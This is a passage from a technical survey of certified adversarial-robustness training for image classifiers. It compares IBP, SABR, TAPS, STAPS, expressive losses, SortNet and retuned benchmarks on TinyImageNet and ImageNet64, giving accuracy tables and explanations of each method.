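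### Two penalties for the warm-up

Neither the initialization nor batch normalization keeps the intervals narrow once training is under way. Shi and colleagues therefore add two penalties to the loss during the warm-up, when the radius grows.

One of them penalizes wide intervals. Let R₀ be the mean radius at the input and R_k the mean radius just before the k-th ReLU. The penalty is the average over all these layers of

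max(0, 1 − R₀/(τR_k)),

with the tolerance τ set to 1/2. It is zero for a layer whose intervals are at most twice as wide as those at the input. If they are ten times as wide, it is 0.8, and it never exceeds 1. Since it depends on a ratio of radii, it already works at the beginning of the warm-up, when the radius is close to zero and the worst-case loss barely differs from the ordinary one.

The upper limit of 1 prevents a layer with enormous intervals from dominating the classification loss, but it also makes the penalty almost flat for such a layer. If the intervals are 20 million times as wide as at the input, narrowing them by 1% reduces the penalty by about a billionth. So the penalty acts mainly on layers with moderately wide intervals, at first the early ones. Later layers benefit indirectly because they receive narrower intervals.

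The other penalty is for an imbalance between active and inactive neurons. In each layer, Shi and colleagues add up the interval centres of the active neurons and of the inactive neurons separately, and take the absolute value of the second sum. They divide the smaller sum by the larger and penalize the layer if the ratio is below τ. Neurons whose intervals contain zero count toward neither sum. A similar term compares how widely the centres spread in the two groups, so that a few extreme neurons can't balance many weak ones.

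Both penalties have the weight λ₀(1 − ε/ε_max), where ε is the current radius, ε_max is the final radius and λ₀ is a constant. The weight falls to zero when ε reaches ε_max, and the network then trains on IBP bounds without the penalties.

### TinyImageNet: 17.87%

The usual figures for this recipe on TinyImageNet at 1/255 are 25.92% standard and 17.87% certified accuracy, with CNN7. The paper's abstract gives a verified error of 82.36%, or 17.64% certified accuracy. The two certified accuracies may come from different versions of the paper, since Müller and colleagues, for example, cite an earlier preprint with a different title. The difference is too small to matter here.

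The results from 2020 and 2021 compare as follows:

| Network and training | Epochs | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN7, IBP (2020) | 800 | 21.46% | 12.04% |
| CNN7, loss fusion (2020) | 800 | 21.58% | 12.69% |
| WideResNet, loss fusion (2020) | 800 | 27.82% | 15.86% |
| CNN7, IBP with the new recipe (2021) | 80 | 25.92% | 17.87% |

Certified accuracy rose by more than five points with the same type of network, the same kind of bounds and a tenth of the training epochs. The 2020 WideResNet still classified more unaltered images correctly, but IBP could certify only 57% of them, compared with 69% of those the new CNN7 classified correctly.

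IBP computed the certificates in both years, so a better verifier does not explain the gain. Image size might explain a little of it. Müller and colleagues note that Xu and colleagues cropped TinyImageNet to 56×56 pixels, while Shi and colleagues did not, so the newer network received about 30% more of each image. With careful tuning, Mao and colleagues later raised IBP's result on this network to 19.82%.

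On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, Shi and colleagues obtained a verified error of 65.03%, compared with 66.94% for CROWN-IBP in 2019. Müller and colleagues later checked the published network for this setting with MN-BaB, a complete verifier. It certified 35.30% of the test images, about a third of a point more than IBP had, and only 35.43% withstood attack. On this network, the verifier that needs the least computation was therefore almost as good as one that needs a lot. The network's accuracy on unaltered images, 48.94%, limited the result.

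The main results do not include ImageNet64. The recipe should suit that dataset, because IBP takes little more computation for 1,000 classes than for ten. auto_LiRPA's *Examples* describes loss fusion as essential for certified training on TinyImageNet and ImageNet64, but it is necessary only for training with linear bounds.

Training time on TinyImageNet fell by a larger factor than the number of epochs, because an epoch with IBP is also faster than one with loss fusion. At the speeds Xu and colleagues measured for CNN7 on four graphics cards, their own 800-epoch schedule would take about 29 hours, while 80 epochs of IBP would take about two and a half hours, or somewhat over three with the larger images.

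### Why later work kept the recipe and the network

CNN7, a plain seven-layer network, predates the recipe; Xu and colleagues had trained it in 2020. The auto_LiRPA command for CIFAR-10 lists it as "cnn_7layer_bn", where "bn" stands for batch normalization. Shi and colleagues compared CNN7 with other architectures, and it did better in every setting. Mao and colleagues give this result as the reason the field adopted it.

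This reversed the 2020 result on TinyImageNet, where the WideResNet had beaten CNN7 by about three points. *CerDEQ* (2022), a paper on certified training for a different kind of network, argues that interval and linear bounds loosen with every layer, so elaborate architectures such as WideResNet and ResNeXt lose the advantage they have in ordinary training. The 2020 results support this for ResNeXt, which beat CNN7 by less than half a point, but not for the WideResNet. The WideResNet might improve with more tuning under the new recipe, but most later papers have used CNN7 and left the question open.

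Müller and colleagues adopted the network, the initialization, the batch normalization and both penalties. Mao and colleagues also used CNN7, and on TinyImageNet they doubled the stride of its last convolution to save computation. The shared network and starting point made it easier to attribute differences between two papers' results to the training loss, although settings such as image size and number of epochs still varied.

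The short schedule also made it practical to use losses that take longer to compute. Müller and colleagues run an eight-step attack on every batch before computing any intervals. They train for 180 epochs on TinyImageNet, more than twice as many as Shi and colleagues. This takes 57 hours on a single consumer graphics card, and 800 epochs would take more than ten days.

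## 2022 to 2024: mixing attacks with interval bounds

By 2021, IBP-trained networks were easy to verify, and their low standard accuracy was the main limit on certified accuracy. From 2022, researchers relaxed the training to allow networks that IBP verifies poorly or not at all, and used slower verifiers to prove robustness afterwards. Within about a year and a half, the best certified accuracy on TinyImageNet rose from about 18% to 26%, and standard accuracy rose even more.

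### Why IBP training costs so much accuracy

IBP's lower bound on a margin is roughly the margin of the original image minus the radius of the interval around it. Training can therefore reduce the loss computed from this bound by raising the margin or by narrowing the interval. In a two-class problem where the margin is 3 for the original image and never falls below 2 in the ball, the true worst-case loss is log(1 + e⁻²) ≈ 0.13. But if IBP's lower bound is only −4, the training loss is log(1 + e⁴) ≈ 4.02. Training then keeps changing the weights to narrow the interval, even though the network already classifies every point in the ball correctly. Researchers call this over-regularization because the loss restricts the weights more than robustness requires.

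In *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation*, Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023) measured how loose IBP's intervals are. They define tightness as the width of an output's exact range divided by the width of its IBP interval. A tightness of 1 means IBP is exact, and a value near 0 means the interval is much wider than the exact range.

They first worked out when IBP gives exact intervals for a network of two affine layers with no ReLU between them. If the weight matrices are W₁ and W₂, the exact output radii are |W₂W₁| times the input radii, while the IBP radii are |W₂||W₁| times the input radii. An input can reach an output through many hidden neurons. Paths with positive and negative weights partly cancel in the true output, but IBP adds their absolute values. The two radii agree only if, for each input and each output, all the paths between them have the same sign.

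This condition greatly limits what the network can compute. Suppose that no weight is zero and that one output rises with both of two inputs, a and b. Then every path from a or b to this output is positive, so each hidden neuron reacts to a and b with the same sign. Any other output that rises with a must also rise with b, so the network cannot output both a + b and a − b. With d inputs and d outputs, only 2d − 1 of the d² signs in the combined matrix can be chosen freely. For d = 100, that is 199 out of 10,000.

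Networks with random weights are far from meeting this condition. A two-layer network with n hidden neurons has an average tightness of about √(π/(2n)), or 0.056 for n = 500, and tightness falls exponentially with depth. Scaling the weights does not change tightness, so the 2021 initialization made the intervals narrower but no tighter relative to the exact ranges.

Training on IBP bounds makes them tighter. Mao and colleagues compared several training methods on CIFAR-10 with a four-layer network. IBP-R, in the table below, trains on attacked images and adds a weak IBP-based penalty. Its accuracies come from earlier work.

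| Training | Radius | Tightness | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On images altered by PGD | 2/255 | 0.001 | 81.2% | not given |
| IBP-R | 2/255 | 0.033 | 78.2% | 62.0% |
| IBP | 2/255 | 0.803 | 63.0% | 51.3% |
| On images altered by PGD | 8/255 | 0.007 | 69.3% | not given |
| IBP-R | 8/255 | 0.124 | 51.4% | 27.9% |
| IBP | 8/255 | 0.977 | 42.2% | 31.0% |

In the PGD-trained network for radius 2/255, the intervals are about a thousand times as wide as the exact ranges. IBP training makes them nearly exact but lowers standard accuracy by 18 points. IBP-R reaches higher certified accuracy than IBP at this radius, even though its intervals are still about 30 times too wide. At 8/255, the IBP-trained network has the higher certified accuracy.

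The radius on the 64×64 datasets is even smaller, at 1/255. In an experiment with a three-layer network on CIFAR-10, the restrictions that come with high tightness reduced certified accuracy at radii up to 0.005, or about 1.3/255, and helped only from about 2.5/255 upwards. If this carries over to larger images, pure IBP training loses certified accuracy at 1/255.

Methods that train on tighter bounds than IBP's have mostly done worse than IBP. Müller and colleagues cite earlier work that attributes this to harder optimization problems. The methods that succeeded kept IBP's bounds and reduced their influence on the loss.

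### SABR: intervals for a small box

Müller and colleagues introduced SABR (Small Adversarial Bounding Regions) in 2022. SABR computes IBP bounds for only a small part of the ball, chosen with the help of an attack. For each training image it works as follows:

1. Run an eight-step PGD attack over the whole ball of radius ε.
2. Choose a box of radius λε, where λ is a fixed number between 0 and 1, and centre it on the attacked image.
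3. If the box sticks out of the ball, move it inwards until it fits.
4. Compute IBP bounds for the box, and train on their cross-entropy.

On TinyImageNet, SABR used λ = 0.4. If the attack raises a pixel value by the full ε, the centre of the box moves back to 0.6ε above the original value, and the box extends from 0.2ε to ε above it. The attacked image is always inside the box. SABR is the same as IBP training at λ = 1, where the box fills the ball, and the same as training on PGD images at λ = 0, where the box shrinks to a point.

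Shrinking the box narrows the intervals after a ReLU more than proportionally. For example, a neuron with centre −0.5 and radius 1 has the interval [−1.5, 0.5] before the ReLU and [0, 0.5] after it. If the radius is only 0.4, the interval is [−0.9, −0.1], which the ReLU maps to the single point 0. Müller and colleagues prove that the average radius after a ReLU grows more than proportionally with the radius before it if negative centres are more common than positive ones, as they are in trained networks.

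On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, SABR training produced a network with nearly as many active neurons as PGD training did, but with few enough ambiguous ReLUs for branch and bound to remain practical. On an ordinary image, 26% of neurons were active with IBP, 36% with SABR and 37% with PGD. The share of ambiguous ReLUs, which a complete verifier may have to split, was 1.2% with IBP, 3.7% with SABR and 65.5% with PGD.

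On TinyImageNet, SABR reached 28.85% standard and 20.46% certified accuracy. That is about three points more than the 2021 recipe on standard accuracy and two and a half points more on certified accuracy. The comparison isn't quite fair, because Müller and colleagues certified their network with MN-BaB, a complete verifier, and trained it for more epochs. Mao and colleagues later trained both methods themselves, used MN-BaB for both, and varied the width of CNN7:

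| Width of CNN7 | IBP, standard / certified | SABR, standard / certified |
|---|---|---|
| Half | 24.47% / 18.76% | 27.56% / 20.54% |
| Normal | 25.33% / 19.46% | 28.63% / 21.21% |
| Double | 25.40% / 19.92% | 28.97% / 21.36% |

At normal width, SABR gains 3.3 points of standard accuracy but only 1.75 points of certified accuracy. Doubling the width adds less than half a point of certified accuracy for either method.

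Müller and colleagues also tested where the small box has to be. They used CIFAR-10 at 2/255, a λ of 0.05 and the first 1,000 test images:

| Position of the box | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Around the PGD image, moved to fit inside the ball (SABR) | 80.4% | 61.0% |
| Around the PGD image, allowed to stick out | 80.0% | 61.9% |
| Placed by a single-step attack | 80.8% | 58.2% |
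| Around the original image | 82.5% | 27.4% |
| Around a random point | 84.1% | 28.3% |

Removing the attack cuts certified accuracy by more than half. Keeping the box inside the ball seems not to matter, since the 0.9-point difference is well within the sampling error for 1,000 images. The second result is hard to reconcile with the idea behind SABR, that the small box should capture the worst image in the ball.

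### Why the certificates remain valid

Unlike the IBP loss, SABR's loss is an upper bound only within the small box, so an image outside the box may have a higher loss. SABR uses a PGD attack to place the box near the worst image, but PGD can miss that image. Papers in this field call such a loss unsound.

This does not affect the validity of the final certificates, because the verifier checks the trained network over the whole ball without using the training loss. A network with badly chosen weights gets few certificates, but each is as valid as one for an IBP-trained network.

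The training loss affects how hard the proofs are to find. On CIFAR-10, Müller and colleagues found that all the verifiers they tried gave nearly the same result at λ = 1. As they lowered λ, the share of images that IBP could certify fell quickly, even though they had trained the networks on IBP bounds. The share that MN-BaB could certify rose at first, because the networks became more accurate, and fell only when λ became very small. SABR's gains therefore depended on earlier progress in complete verifiers.

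### TAPS and STAPS: intervals first, attacks later

IBP's excess width builds up from layer to layer, so the later layers contribute much of it. In *Connecting Certified and Adversarial Training* (2023), Mao, Müller and colleagues proposed stopping the interval computation partway through the network. Their method, TAPS, uses IBP on the first layers to get an interval for each neuron at the stopping point, then runs a PGD attack on the remaining layers. The attack searches within these intervals for a harmful combination of neuron values, rather than for harmful pixel values as ordinary PGD does.

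IBP overestimates the worst-case loss because its intervals include combinations of values that no image in the ball can produce, while PGD may underestimate it by missing the worst combination. TAPS relies on these errors roughly cancelling. For a small network on handwritten digits, Mao and colleagues compared the TAPS and SABR estimates with the exact worst-case loss from a solver, and the average error of TAPS was about a fifth of SABR's.

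TAPS attacks each margin separately. A single attack on the cross-entropy looks for one point that is bad for all the margins together, and the network may classify that point correctly while misclassifying another point in the same intervals. Separate attacks avoid this problem but require far more computation, since TinyImageNet has 199 wrong classes for each image.

#### The gradient connector

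Training requires gradients for all the weights, but the attack stops them from reaching the first layers. Those layers determine the ends of the intervals, while the loss depends on the point the attack selected between those ends. To train the first layers, the method needs a rule for how that point moves when the ends move.

Suppose that a neuron's interval is [l, u] and the attack selected the value z. One could let z follow an end only if it lies exactly on it. But attacks often stop inside the interval, and the first layers would then learn nothing. Mao and colleagues instead let z follow the lower end at the rate

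max(0, 1 − (z − l)/(c(u − l))),

with c = 1/2 and a mirrored formula for the upper end. For the interval [0, 4], a value of 0 follows the lower end fully, a value of 1 follows it at half the rate, and a value of 2 follows neither end. They call this rule the gradient connector.

An earlier method, COLT, also combined bounds for the first layers with attacks on the rest, but it passed no gradients between the two parts. It had to train the network in stages, moving the dividing line through the layers. Training a four-layer network took almost two days, and the first layers never learned to produce tight bounds.

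#### Results on TinyImageNet

TAPS trains on the product of its own loss and the IBP loss, since its own loss alone gives networks that are too hard to verify. A weight sets how much the TAPS part counts in the gradient relative to the IBP part. On TinyImageNet, Mao and colleagues obtained:

| Weight of the TAPS part | Standard accuracy | Adversarial accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
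| IBP loss alone | 25.00% | 19.72% | 19.72% |
| 1 | 25.83% | 20.24% | 20.22% |
| 5 (the main result) | 28.34% | 20.94% | 20.82% |
| 10 | 28.23% | 21.05% | 20.89% |
| 20 | 28.44% | 20.68% | 20.44% |

The official result for TAPS is 28.34% standard and 20.82% certified accuracy. Mao and colleagues' own run with the IBP loss alone reached 19.72% certified accuracy, so TAPS itself adds 1.1 points, along with 3.3 points of standard accuracy. They also compare TAPS with the 17.87% certified accuracy from 2021, but nearly two of the almost three points between those results come from other differences between the papers.

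STAPS combines SABR, which narrows the intervals in all layers, with TAPS, which removes excess width only from the later ones. It attacks the image, propagates a small box around the perturbed image through the first layers, and then attacks the remaining layers within the resulting intervals. On TinyImageNet, the box had a radius of 0.6ε, and the attacked part of the network contained the last two ReLU layers. STAPS reached 28.98% standard and 22.16% certified accuracy, the best published figures at the time. Another 0.24% of the images withstood attack but were not certified, so a better verifier could have added at most that much.

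Training STAPS took 861,639 seconds (ten days) on one graphics card, compared with three and a half days for TAPS. (De Palma and colleagues mistakenly list the TAPS time, about 306,000 seconds, for STAPS.) Few groups could have the computing power to tune a method that takes ten days to train. With the attacked part reduced to one ReLU layer, STAPS took four days and still certified 22.04%.

### Expressive losses: a weighted mix

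SABR, TAPS and STAPS all try to estimate the worst-case loss more accurately. De Palma and colleagues doubted that this accuracy explained the methods' success. They proposed that a good loss mainly needs an adjustable parameter that shifts training smoothly from attacks to IBP bounds.

Let x′ be an attacked version of the image, m_i(x′) its margins, and b_i the IBP lower bounds on the margins over the whole ball. L_attack is the cross-entropy computed from the m_i(x′), and L_IBP is the one computed from the b_i. The true worst-case loss lies between them. De Palma and colleagues call a family of losses L_α expressive if it meets these conditions for α between 0 and 1:

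- L_α always lies between L_attack and L_IBP.
- L_α changes continuously with α and increases as α does.
- L_0 equals L_attack, and L_1 equals L_IBP.

They prove that SABR meets this definition, with λ in the role of α. They then construct three simpler examples. CC-IBP (for "convex combination") mixes the margins before computing the loss:

L_CC = log(1 + Σ exp(−[(1 − α) m_i(x′) + α b_i])).

MTL-IBP (for "multi-task learning") mixes the losses themselves:

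L_MTL = (1 − α) L_attack + α L_IBP.

Exp-IBP mixes the logarithms of the losses, which puts α in the exponents:

L_Exp = L_attack^(1 − α) · L_IBP^α.

Take two classes, an attacked margin of 0.5, an IBP bound of −9.5 and α = 0.05. The network withstands the attack on this image, but IBP is far from certifying it. The attack loss is log(1 + e^(−0.5)) ≈ 0.47 and the IBP loss is log(1 + e^9.5) ≈ 9.50. For CC-IBP, the mixed margin is

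0.95 · 0.5 + 0.05 · (−9.5) = 0.475 − 0.475 = 0,

so the loss is log 2 ≈ 0.69. MTL-IBP gives 0.95 · 0.47 + 0.05 · 9.50 ≈ 0.93, and Exp-IBP gives 0.47^0.95 · 9.50^0.05 ≈ 0.55. For the cross-entropy, MTL-IBP is never lower than either of the other two at the same α. The same value of α therefore means different things in different losses.

The losses also differ on images where attacks fail by a wide margin. If the attacked margin in the example rises from 0.5 to 5 and the IBP bound stays at −9.5, the mixed margin under CC-IBP is 4.275. The loss is then close to zero, and training does little to improve the bound. MTL-IBP still includes 5% of the full IBP loss, and its gradient with respect to the bound is about 70 times as large. MTL-IBP therefore trains the network more strongly to be verifiable on these images.

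Gowal and colleagues had already mixed the IBP loss with the ordinary loss in 2018, and Fan and Li had tried an equal mix of attack loss and IBP loss in 2021, as a baseline for a more complicated method. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, that baseline had a certified accuracy of 26.22% under IBP, while MTL-IBP with the same equal mix reaches 34.61%. De Palma and colleagues attribute the difference to Fan and Li's stage-by-stage training and to MTL-IBP's use of the 2021 initialization and penalties.

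#### Results on TinyImageNet

De Palma and colleagues trained CNN7 for 160 epochs with a single-step attack, which is much faster than the eight-step attack in SABR. On TinyImageNet they set α to 0.01 for CC-IBP and MTL-IBP and to 0.04 for Exp-IBP. They also trained SABR again, with the settings they had chosen for CC-IBP. The results at 1/255, with the earlier figures for comparison, are:

| Training | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy |
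|---|---|---|
| SABR, original result | 28.85% | 20.46% |
| TAPS | 28.34% | 20.82% |
| STAPS | 28.98% | 22.16% |
| SABR, trained by De Palma and colleagues | 38.68% | 25.85% |
| MTL-IBP | 37.56% | 26.09% |
| Exp-IBP | 38.71% | 26.18% |
| CC-IBP | 38.61% | 26.39% |

The new losses beat STAPS by about 4 points of certified accuracy and at least 8.5 points of standard accuracy. CC-IBP and MTL-IBP also trained in about 18 hours on one graphics card, compared with 10 days for STAPS on a different card.

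But SABR, a method from 2022, does almost as well with the new settings. They raised its certified accuracy by 5.4 points, while the four losses in the lower half of the table differ by only about half a point. Most of the progress on TinyImageNet in this period therefore came from better settings, and very little from changes to the loss.

De Palma and colleagues lowered λ from the 0.4 used by Müller and colleagues to 0.01, which shrinks the small box almost to a point. They also made the ℓ1 penalty 50 times as strong. This penalty adds a multiple of the sum of all absolute weights to the loss. IBP multiplies its radii by these absolute weights, so the penalty helps the IBP loss limit the width of the intervals. De Palma and colleagues attribute the weaker original SABR result to insufficient tuning and regularization. They didn't retrain TAPS or STAPS, which might have gained just as much.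 Later benchmarks, such as the one by Kaulen and colleagues, retuned the older methods as well.

De Palma and colleagues followed the usual practice of tuning on the validation images, which makes the figures somewhat too high. Their separate study on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 suggests that the effect is small. When they chose α on images held back from the training set, CC-IBP reached 63.70% certified accuracy on the test images, compared with 63.78% when they tuned on the test images.

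#### Does a better estimate of the worst case help?

The same CIFAR-10 study tested the assumption behind SABR and TAPS. For several values of α, De Palma and colleagues ran branch and bound for 15 seconds on each margin to get a close upper bound on the true worst-case loss, then compared that bound with the training loss.

The training loss closest to the true worst-case loss often didn't produce the best network. At 2/255, CC-IBP's loss was closest to the worst case at α = 0.003. Training with α = 0.01 overestimated the worst case, but it raised certified accuracy from 61.12% to 63.70% and lowered standard accuracy by only two points. At 8/255, losses that underestimated the worst case gave the best balance of the two accuracies. The purpose of α is therefore to make the network just verifiable enough for the verifier being used, and how closely the loss matches the worst case is a poor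 guide to choosing it.

The attack is necessary at small radii, as it was for SABR. When De Palma and colleagues replaced the attacked image in CC-IBP with the original one and raised α to compensate, certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 fell from 62.94% with a single-step attack to 38.80%. Using eight attack steps instead of one added less than a percentage point. At 8/255, removing the attack lowered certified accuracy by only about two points.

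#### IBP can no longer certify the networks

De Palma and colleagues checked the same TinyImageNet networks with three verifiers of increasing strength:

| Training | IBP | Better of IBP and CROWN | Branch and bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| CC-IBP | 0.05% | 23.58% | 26.39% |
| MTL-IBP | 0.11% | 23.65% | 26.09% |
| Exp-IBP | 0.01% | 22.96% | 26.18% |

IBP certifies five of the 10,000 images for the CC-IBP network, although IBP bounds were part of its training loss. At α = 0.01, the IBP part of the loss only needs to narrow the intervals enough for tighter verifiers to succeed. CROWN certifies most of the images that branch and bound does, and more than a complete verifier certified for the STAPS network. The improvement since STAPS therefore doesn't depend on long searches, which add only two to three points.

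### SortNet: a network that limits its own changes

In *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2022) instead replaced the usual affine layers and ReLUs with neurons that can never amplify a change in their inputs. If no pixel value changes by more than ε, no class score can either. The network is therefore 1-Lipschitz with respect to the largest change in any input.

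Certification then takes a single run of the network, without interval propagation or a time limit. Within the ball, the correct class's score can fall by at most ε and any other class's score can rise by at most ε, so each margin falls by at most 2ε. An image is certified if all its margins exceed 2ε, which is about 0.008 at a radius of 1/255.

An ordinary network can also satisfy this condition if the absolute values of each neuron's weights add up to at most 1, but then it can't represent some simple functions. Zhang and colleagues prove that, for inputs between 0 and 1, any such network used to compute the largest of d numbers must be off by at least 1/2 − 1/(2d) on some input. For 100 numbers, that is 0.495, barely better than the maximum error of 0.5 from always answering 1/2. The largest of several numbers is itself a 1-Lipschitz function, so the limitation comes from the type of neuron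 and not from the 1-Lipschitz condition.

In their network, SortNet, each neuron therefore sorts its values from largest to smallest and adds them up with weights that shrink by a constant factor ρ from one rank to the next. At ρ = 0, only the largest value counts. Sorting in every neuron would be slow, so training uses a random estimate that is correct on average. A neuron can produce such an estimate by ignoring each value with probability ρ and taking the largest of the rest. It then selects the largest value with probability 1 − ρ, the second largest with probability ρ(1 − ρ), and so on, and these probabilities match the required weights.

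SortNet reached 25.69% standard and 18.18% certified accuracy on TinyImageNet. Its certified accuracy is slightly higher than that of the 2021 recipe, but about two points below that of SABR, which appeared in the same month. On CIFAR-10, SortNet certified 40.39% of the images at radius 8/255, about five points more than any of the expressive losses, but at 2/255 it certified 56.94%, compared with 63.78% for CC-IBP. The built-in limit on changes seems to help when the ball is large, but the 64×64 datasets are almost always tested with a small one.

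### ImageNet64: from 8.73% to 13.30%

SABR, TAPS and STAPS first appeared without results on ImageNet64. SortNet was the first method to improve on the 8.73% that Xu and colleagues had reached in 2020. It certified 9.54% of the images, with a standard accuracy of 14.79%, and Zhang and colleagues report that it trained 22 times as fast as the previous best method. De Palma and colleagues then trained all four expressive losses on the dataset. Their paper gives these figures for a radius of 1/255:

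| Training | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| IBP (2018) | 15.96% | 6.13% |
| Loss fusion (2020) | 16.23% | 8.73% |
| SortNet (2022) | 14.79% | 9.54% |
| CC-IBP | 19.62% | 11.87% |
| MTL-IBP | 20.15% | 12.13% |
| SABR, trained by De Palma and colleagues | 20.33% | 12.39% |
| Exp-IBP | 22.73% | 13.30% |

Until then, standard accuracy had stayed at about 16% or below, and every gain in certified accuracy had come from certifying a larger share of the correctly classified images. SortNet certified 65% of them. Exp-IBP certified only 59%, but it classified about 50% more images correctly than SortNet.

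Complete verification accounts for a small part of the progress. Verified with only IBP and CROWN, the CC-IBP, MTL-IBP and Exp-IBP networks have certified accuracies of 10.64%, 10.87% and 11.42%, all above SortNet's 9.54%. Training with CC-IBP took 80 epochs and just under four days on one graphics card, about half the time listed for SortNet, though on different hardware.

It is unclear how much of the gain over older IBP training comes from the new losses. The only pure IBP result in the comparison dates from 2018, and De Palma and colleagues give no result for IBP with the 2021 recipe on ImageNet64. On TinyImageNet, that recipe alone had raised CNN7's certified accuracy by more than five points.

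Exp-IBP's lead over the other three losses is also weaker evidence than it looks. Branch and bound on ImageNet64 took so much computation that De Palma and colleagues tried it only on networks with α of at least 0.05, and all four results use α = 0.05. At equal α, Exp-IBP has a lower loss than MTL-IBP and restricts the network less. On TinyImageNet, where they could choose α freely, they chose 0.04 for Exp-IBP and 0.01 for the other three losses. They suspect that smaller values would give better results on ImageNet64 too, but the networks would then be harder to verify.

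## 2025 and 2026: retuned baselines, distillation and the current best numbers

In 2023, De Palma and colleagues raised SABR's certified accuracy on TinyImageNet from 20.46% to 25.85%, mostly by changing its settings. This also cast doubt on the older figures for IBP, CROWN-IBP, TAPS and STAPS, since nobody had tuned those methods as carefully. In 2025 and 2026, two groups retrained old and new methods side by side and tuned them all. Two other papers added a second network as a teacher during training.

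### One library for all the methods

Mao and colleagues rewrote IBP, CROWN-IBP, SABR, TAPS, STAPS and MTL-IBP in a single library, *CTBENCH*. They found two faults in the existing code, both in batch normalization. Batch normalization uses the mean and standard deviation of each layer's values over the current batch of images, and keeps running averages of these statistics for later use.

When a batch is too large for a graphics card's memory, programs split it into parts, process them in turn and add up the gradients before updating the weights. The old code normalized each part with its own statistics, which are noisier than the full batch's, so it lost much of the benefit of a large batch. *CTBENCH* computes the statistics for the full batch first and uses them for every part.

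The other fault is that the statistics changed between two steps of the same update. The old code typically used the running averages for the PGD attack and the loss under attack, but the current batch's statistics for the ordinary loss. The two losses therefore belonged to slightly different networks, and training could not sensibly combine them. *CTBENCH* fixes the statistics once per batch and can therefore train on

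(1 − w) · (ordinary loss) + w · (robust loss),

where the robust loss is that of IBP, SABR or whichever method is in use. For MTL-IBP on TinyImageNet, the best w was 0.7.

All the methods use CNN7 with the 2021 initialization and warm-up penalties, and MN-BaB checks each network with the same time limit. Mao and colleagues also searched for a suitable ℓ1 penalty for each method, because networks trained with the published settings often overfit heavily. They used the same random seed for every main result, whereas they write that the older papers reported the best of three seeds.

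The table gives standard and certified accuracy on TinyImageNet at 1/255:

| Method | Earlier figures | Mao and colleagues, main result | Certified, mean of three seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 25.92% / 17.87% | 26.77% / 19.82% | 19.87% |
| CROWN-IBP | 25.62% / 17.93% | 28.44% / 22.14% | 21.69% |
| SABR | 28.85% / 20.46% | 30.58% / 20.96% | 21.14% |
| TAPS | 28.34% / 20.82% | 28.64% / 21.58% | 21.54% |
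| STAPS | 28.98% / 22.16% | 30.63% / 22.31% | 22.03% |
| MTL-IBP | 37.56% / 26.09% | 35.97% / 27.73% | 27.49% |

(The earlier CROWN-IBP figure is credited to Xu and colleagues, but their best TinyImageNet result in 2020 was 15.86%. It probably comes from a later run with the 2021 recipe.)

CROWN-IBP gained the most, about four points, so this 2019 method now matches TAPS and STAPS from 2023. STAPS's lead over IBP shrank from 4.3 points to 2.5. MTL-IBP's lead barely changed, from 8.2 points to 7.9.

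Mao and colleagues argue that nobody can cleanly separate how much of this progress comes from the corrected code and how much from tuning, because the corrections made new settings available, such as values of w below 1. In their one example, IBP on handwritten digits at a radius of 0.3, the new code with the old settings raised certified accuracy from the published 93.10% to 93.18%, and tuning raised it to 93.80%, so almost all of the gain came from tuning. On TinyImageNet, IBP reached 19.04% without any ℓ1 penalty and 19.82% with a well-chosen one.

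The tuning was also uneven. SABR's 20.96% is almost five points below what De Palma and colleagues reached with the same method in 2023, when they shrank its box to a hundredth of the ball's radius. Mao and colleagues mostly kept the published box sizes, which for TinyImageNet meant 0.4 of the radius, and their search only tried larger ones. The search therefore left out SABR's best settings, which makes the comparison unfair even with a shared library.

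MTL-IBP's certified accuracy rose by 1.6 points, but its standard accuracy fell by the same amount. The weight of the IBP loss, α, was 0.05 instead of 0.01, and a larger α makes a network easier to certify but usually less accurate. Part of the improvement may therefore come from a different trade-off between certified and standard accuracy.

### Comparing the whole trade-off

Kaulen and colleagues therefore compare sets of networks. One network dominates another if it is at least as good on both standard and certified accuracy and better on one of them. The networks that no other network dominates form the Pareto front, along which one accuracy can rise only if the other falls. If one method's front lies entirely above another's, that method is better whichever accuracy matters more.

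To find the fronts, they ran an automatic search over about a dozen settings per method. Some were familiar, such as the learning rate, the ℓ1 penalty and α. Others had received little attention, such as the radius used in training, which could be up to twice the radius used in the final test. The search works as follows:

1. Train ten networks with random settings and measure both accuracies.
2. Fit a statistical model that predicts each accuracy from the settings, along with how uncertain the prediction is.
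3. Train a network with the settings that the model expects to improve the front the most.
4. Add the result to the data and repeat, up to 100 networks.

They ran this three times per method, producing 300 networks for each dataset and radius. Complete verification of all 300 would have taken too long, so during the search they counted only the images that IBP, CROWN-IBP or CROWN could certify. They then ran αβ-CROWN, a complete verifier, on selected networks from the front. On TinyImageNet, the search for MTL-IBP alone took 1,577 hours, or about 66 days, on H100 graphics cards.

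For each method, they list two networks from the front:

| Method | Standard / certified | Standard / certified |
|---|---|---|
| IBP | 34.24% / 20.79% | 32.12% / 21.60% |
| CROWN-IBP | 32.38% / 20.71% | 30.82% / 22.20% |
| SABR | 42.10% / 27.42% | 40.61% / 28.86% |
| MTL-IBP | 39.80% / 30.45% | 39.75% / 30.67% |

MTL-IBP beats its *CTBENCH* result by almost four points of standard accuracy and three points of certified accuracy, so this time both improved. SABR's certified accuracy is now 8.4 points higher than in its 2022 paper, slightly more than the 8.2-point gap between the original results for IBP and MTL-IBP. That gap had looked like two years of progress from research on new losses.

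The choice of loss still matters. The better of the two IBP networks certifies 21.60%, nine points less than MTL-IBP, although IBP received the same number of trials. Mixing attacks with interval bounds therefore keeps a large advantage on TinyImageNet after tuning, but tuning removes most of the difference between the two ways of mixing them. MTL-IBP originally led SABR by 5.6 points and now leads by at most 1.8, and the networks with the highest standard accuracy were trained with SABR.

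A statistical analysis of the trials found that the most important changes for MTL-IBP on TinyImageNet were a larger radius and a smaller α. These have opposing effects, since a larger radius widens the intervals and strengthens the attack, while a smaller α reduces the weight of the interval bounds. A search that varies one setting at a time can easily miss this combination. IBP did better with more weight on the ordinary loss, which Gowal and colleagues had included in 2018 but later papers dropped.

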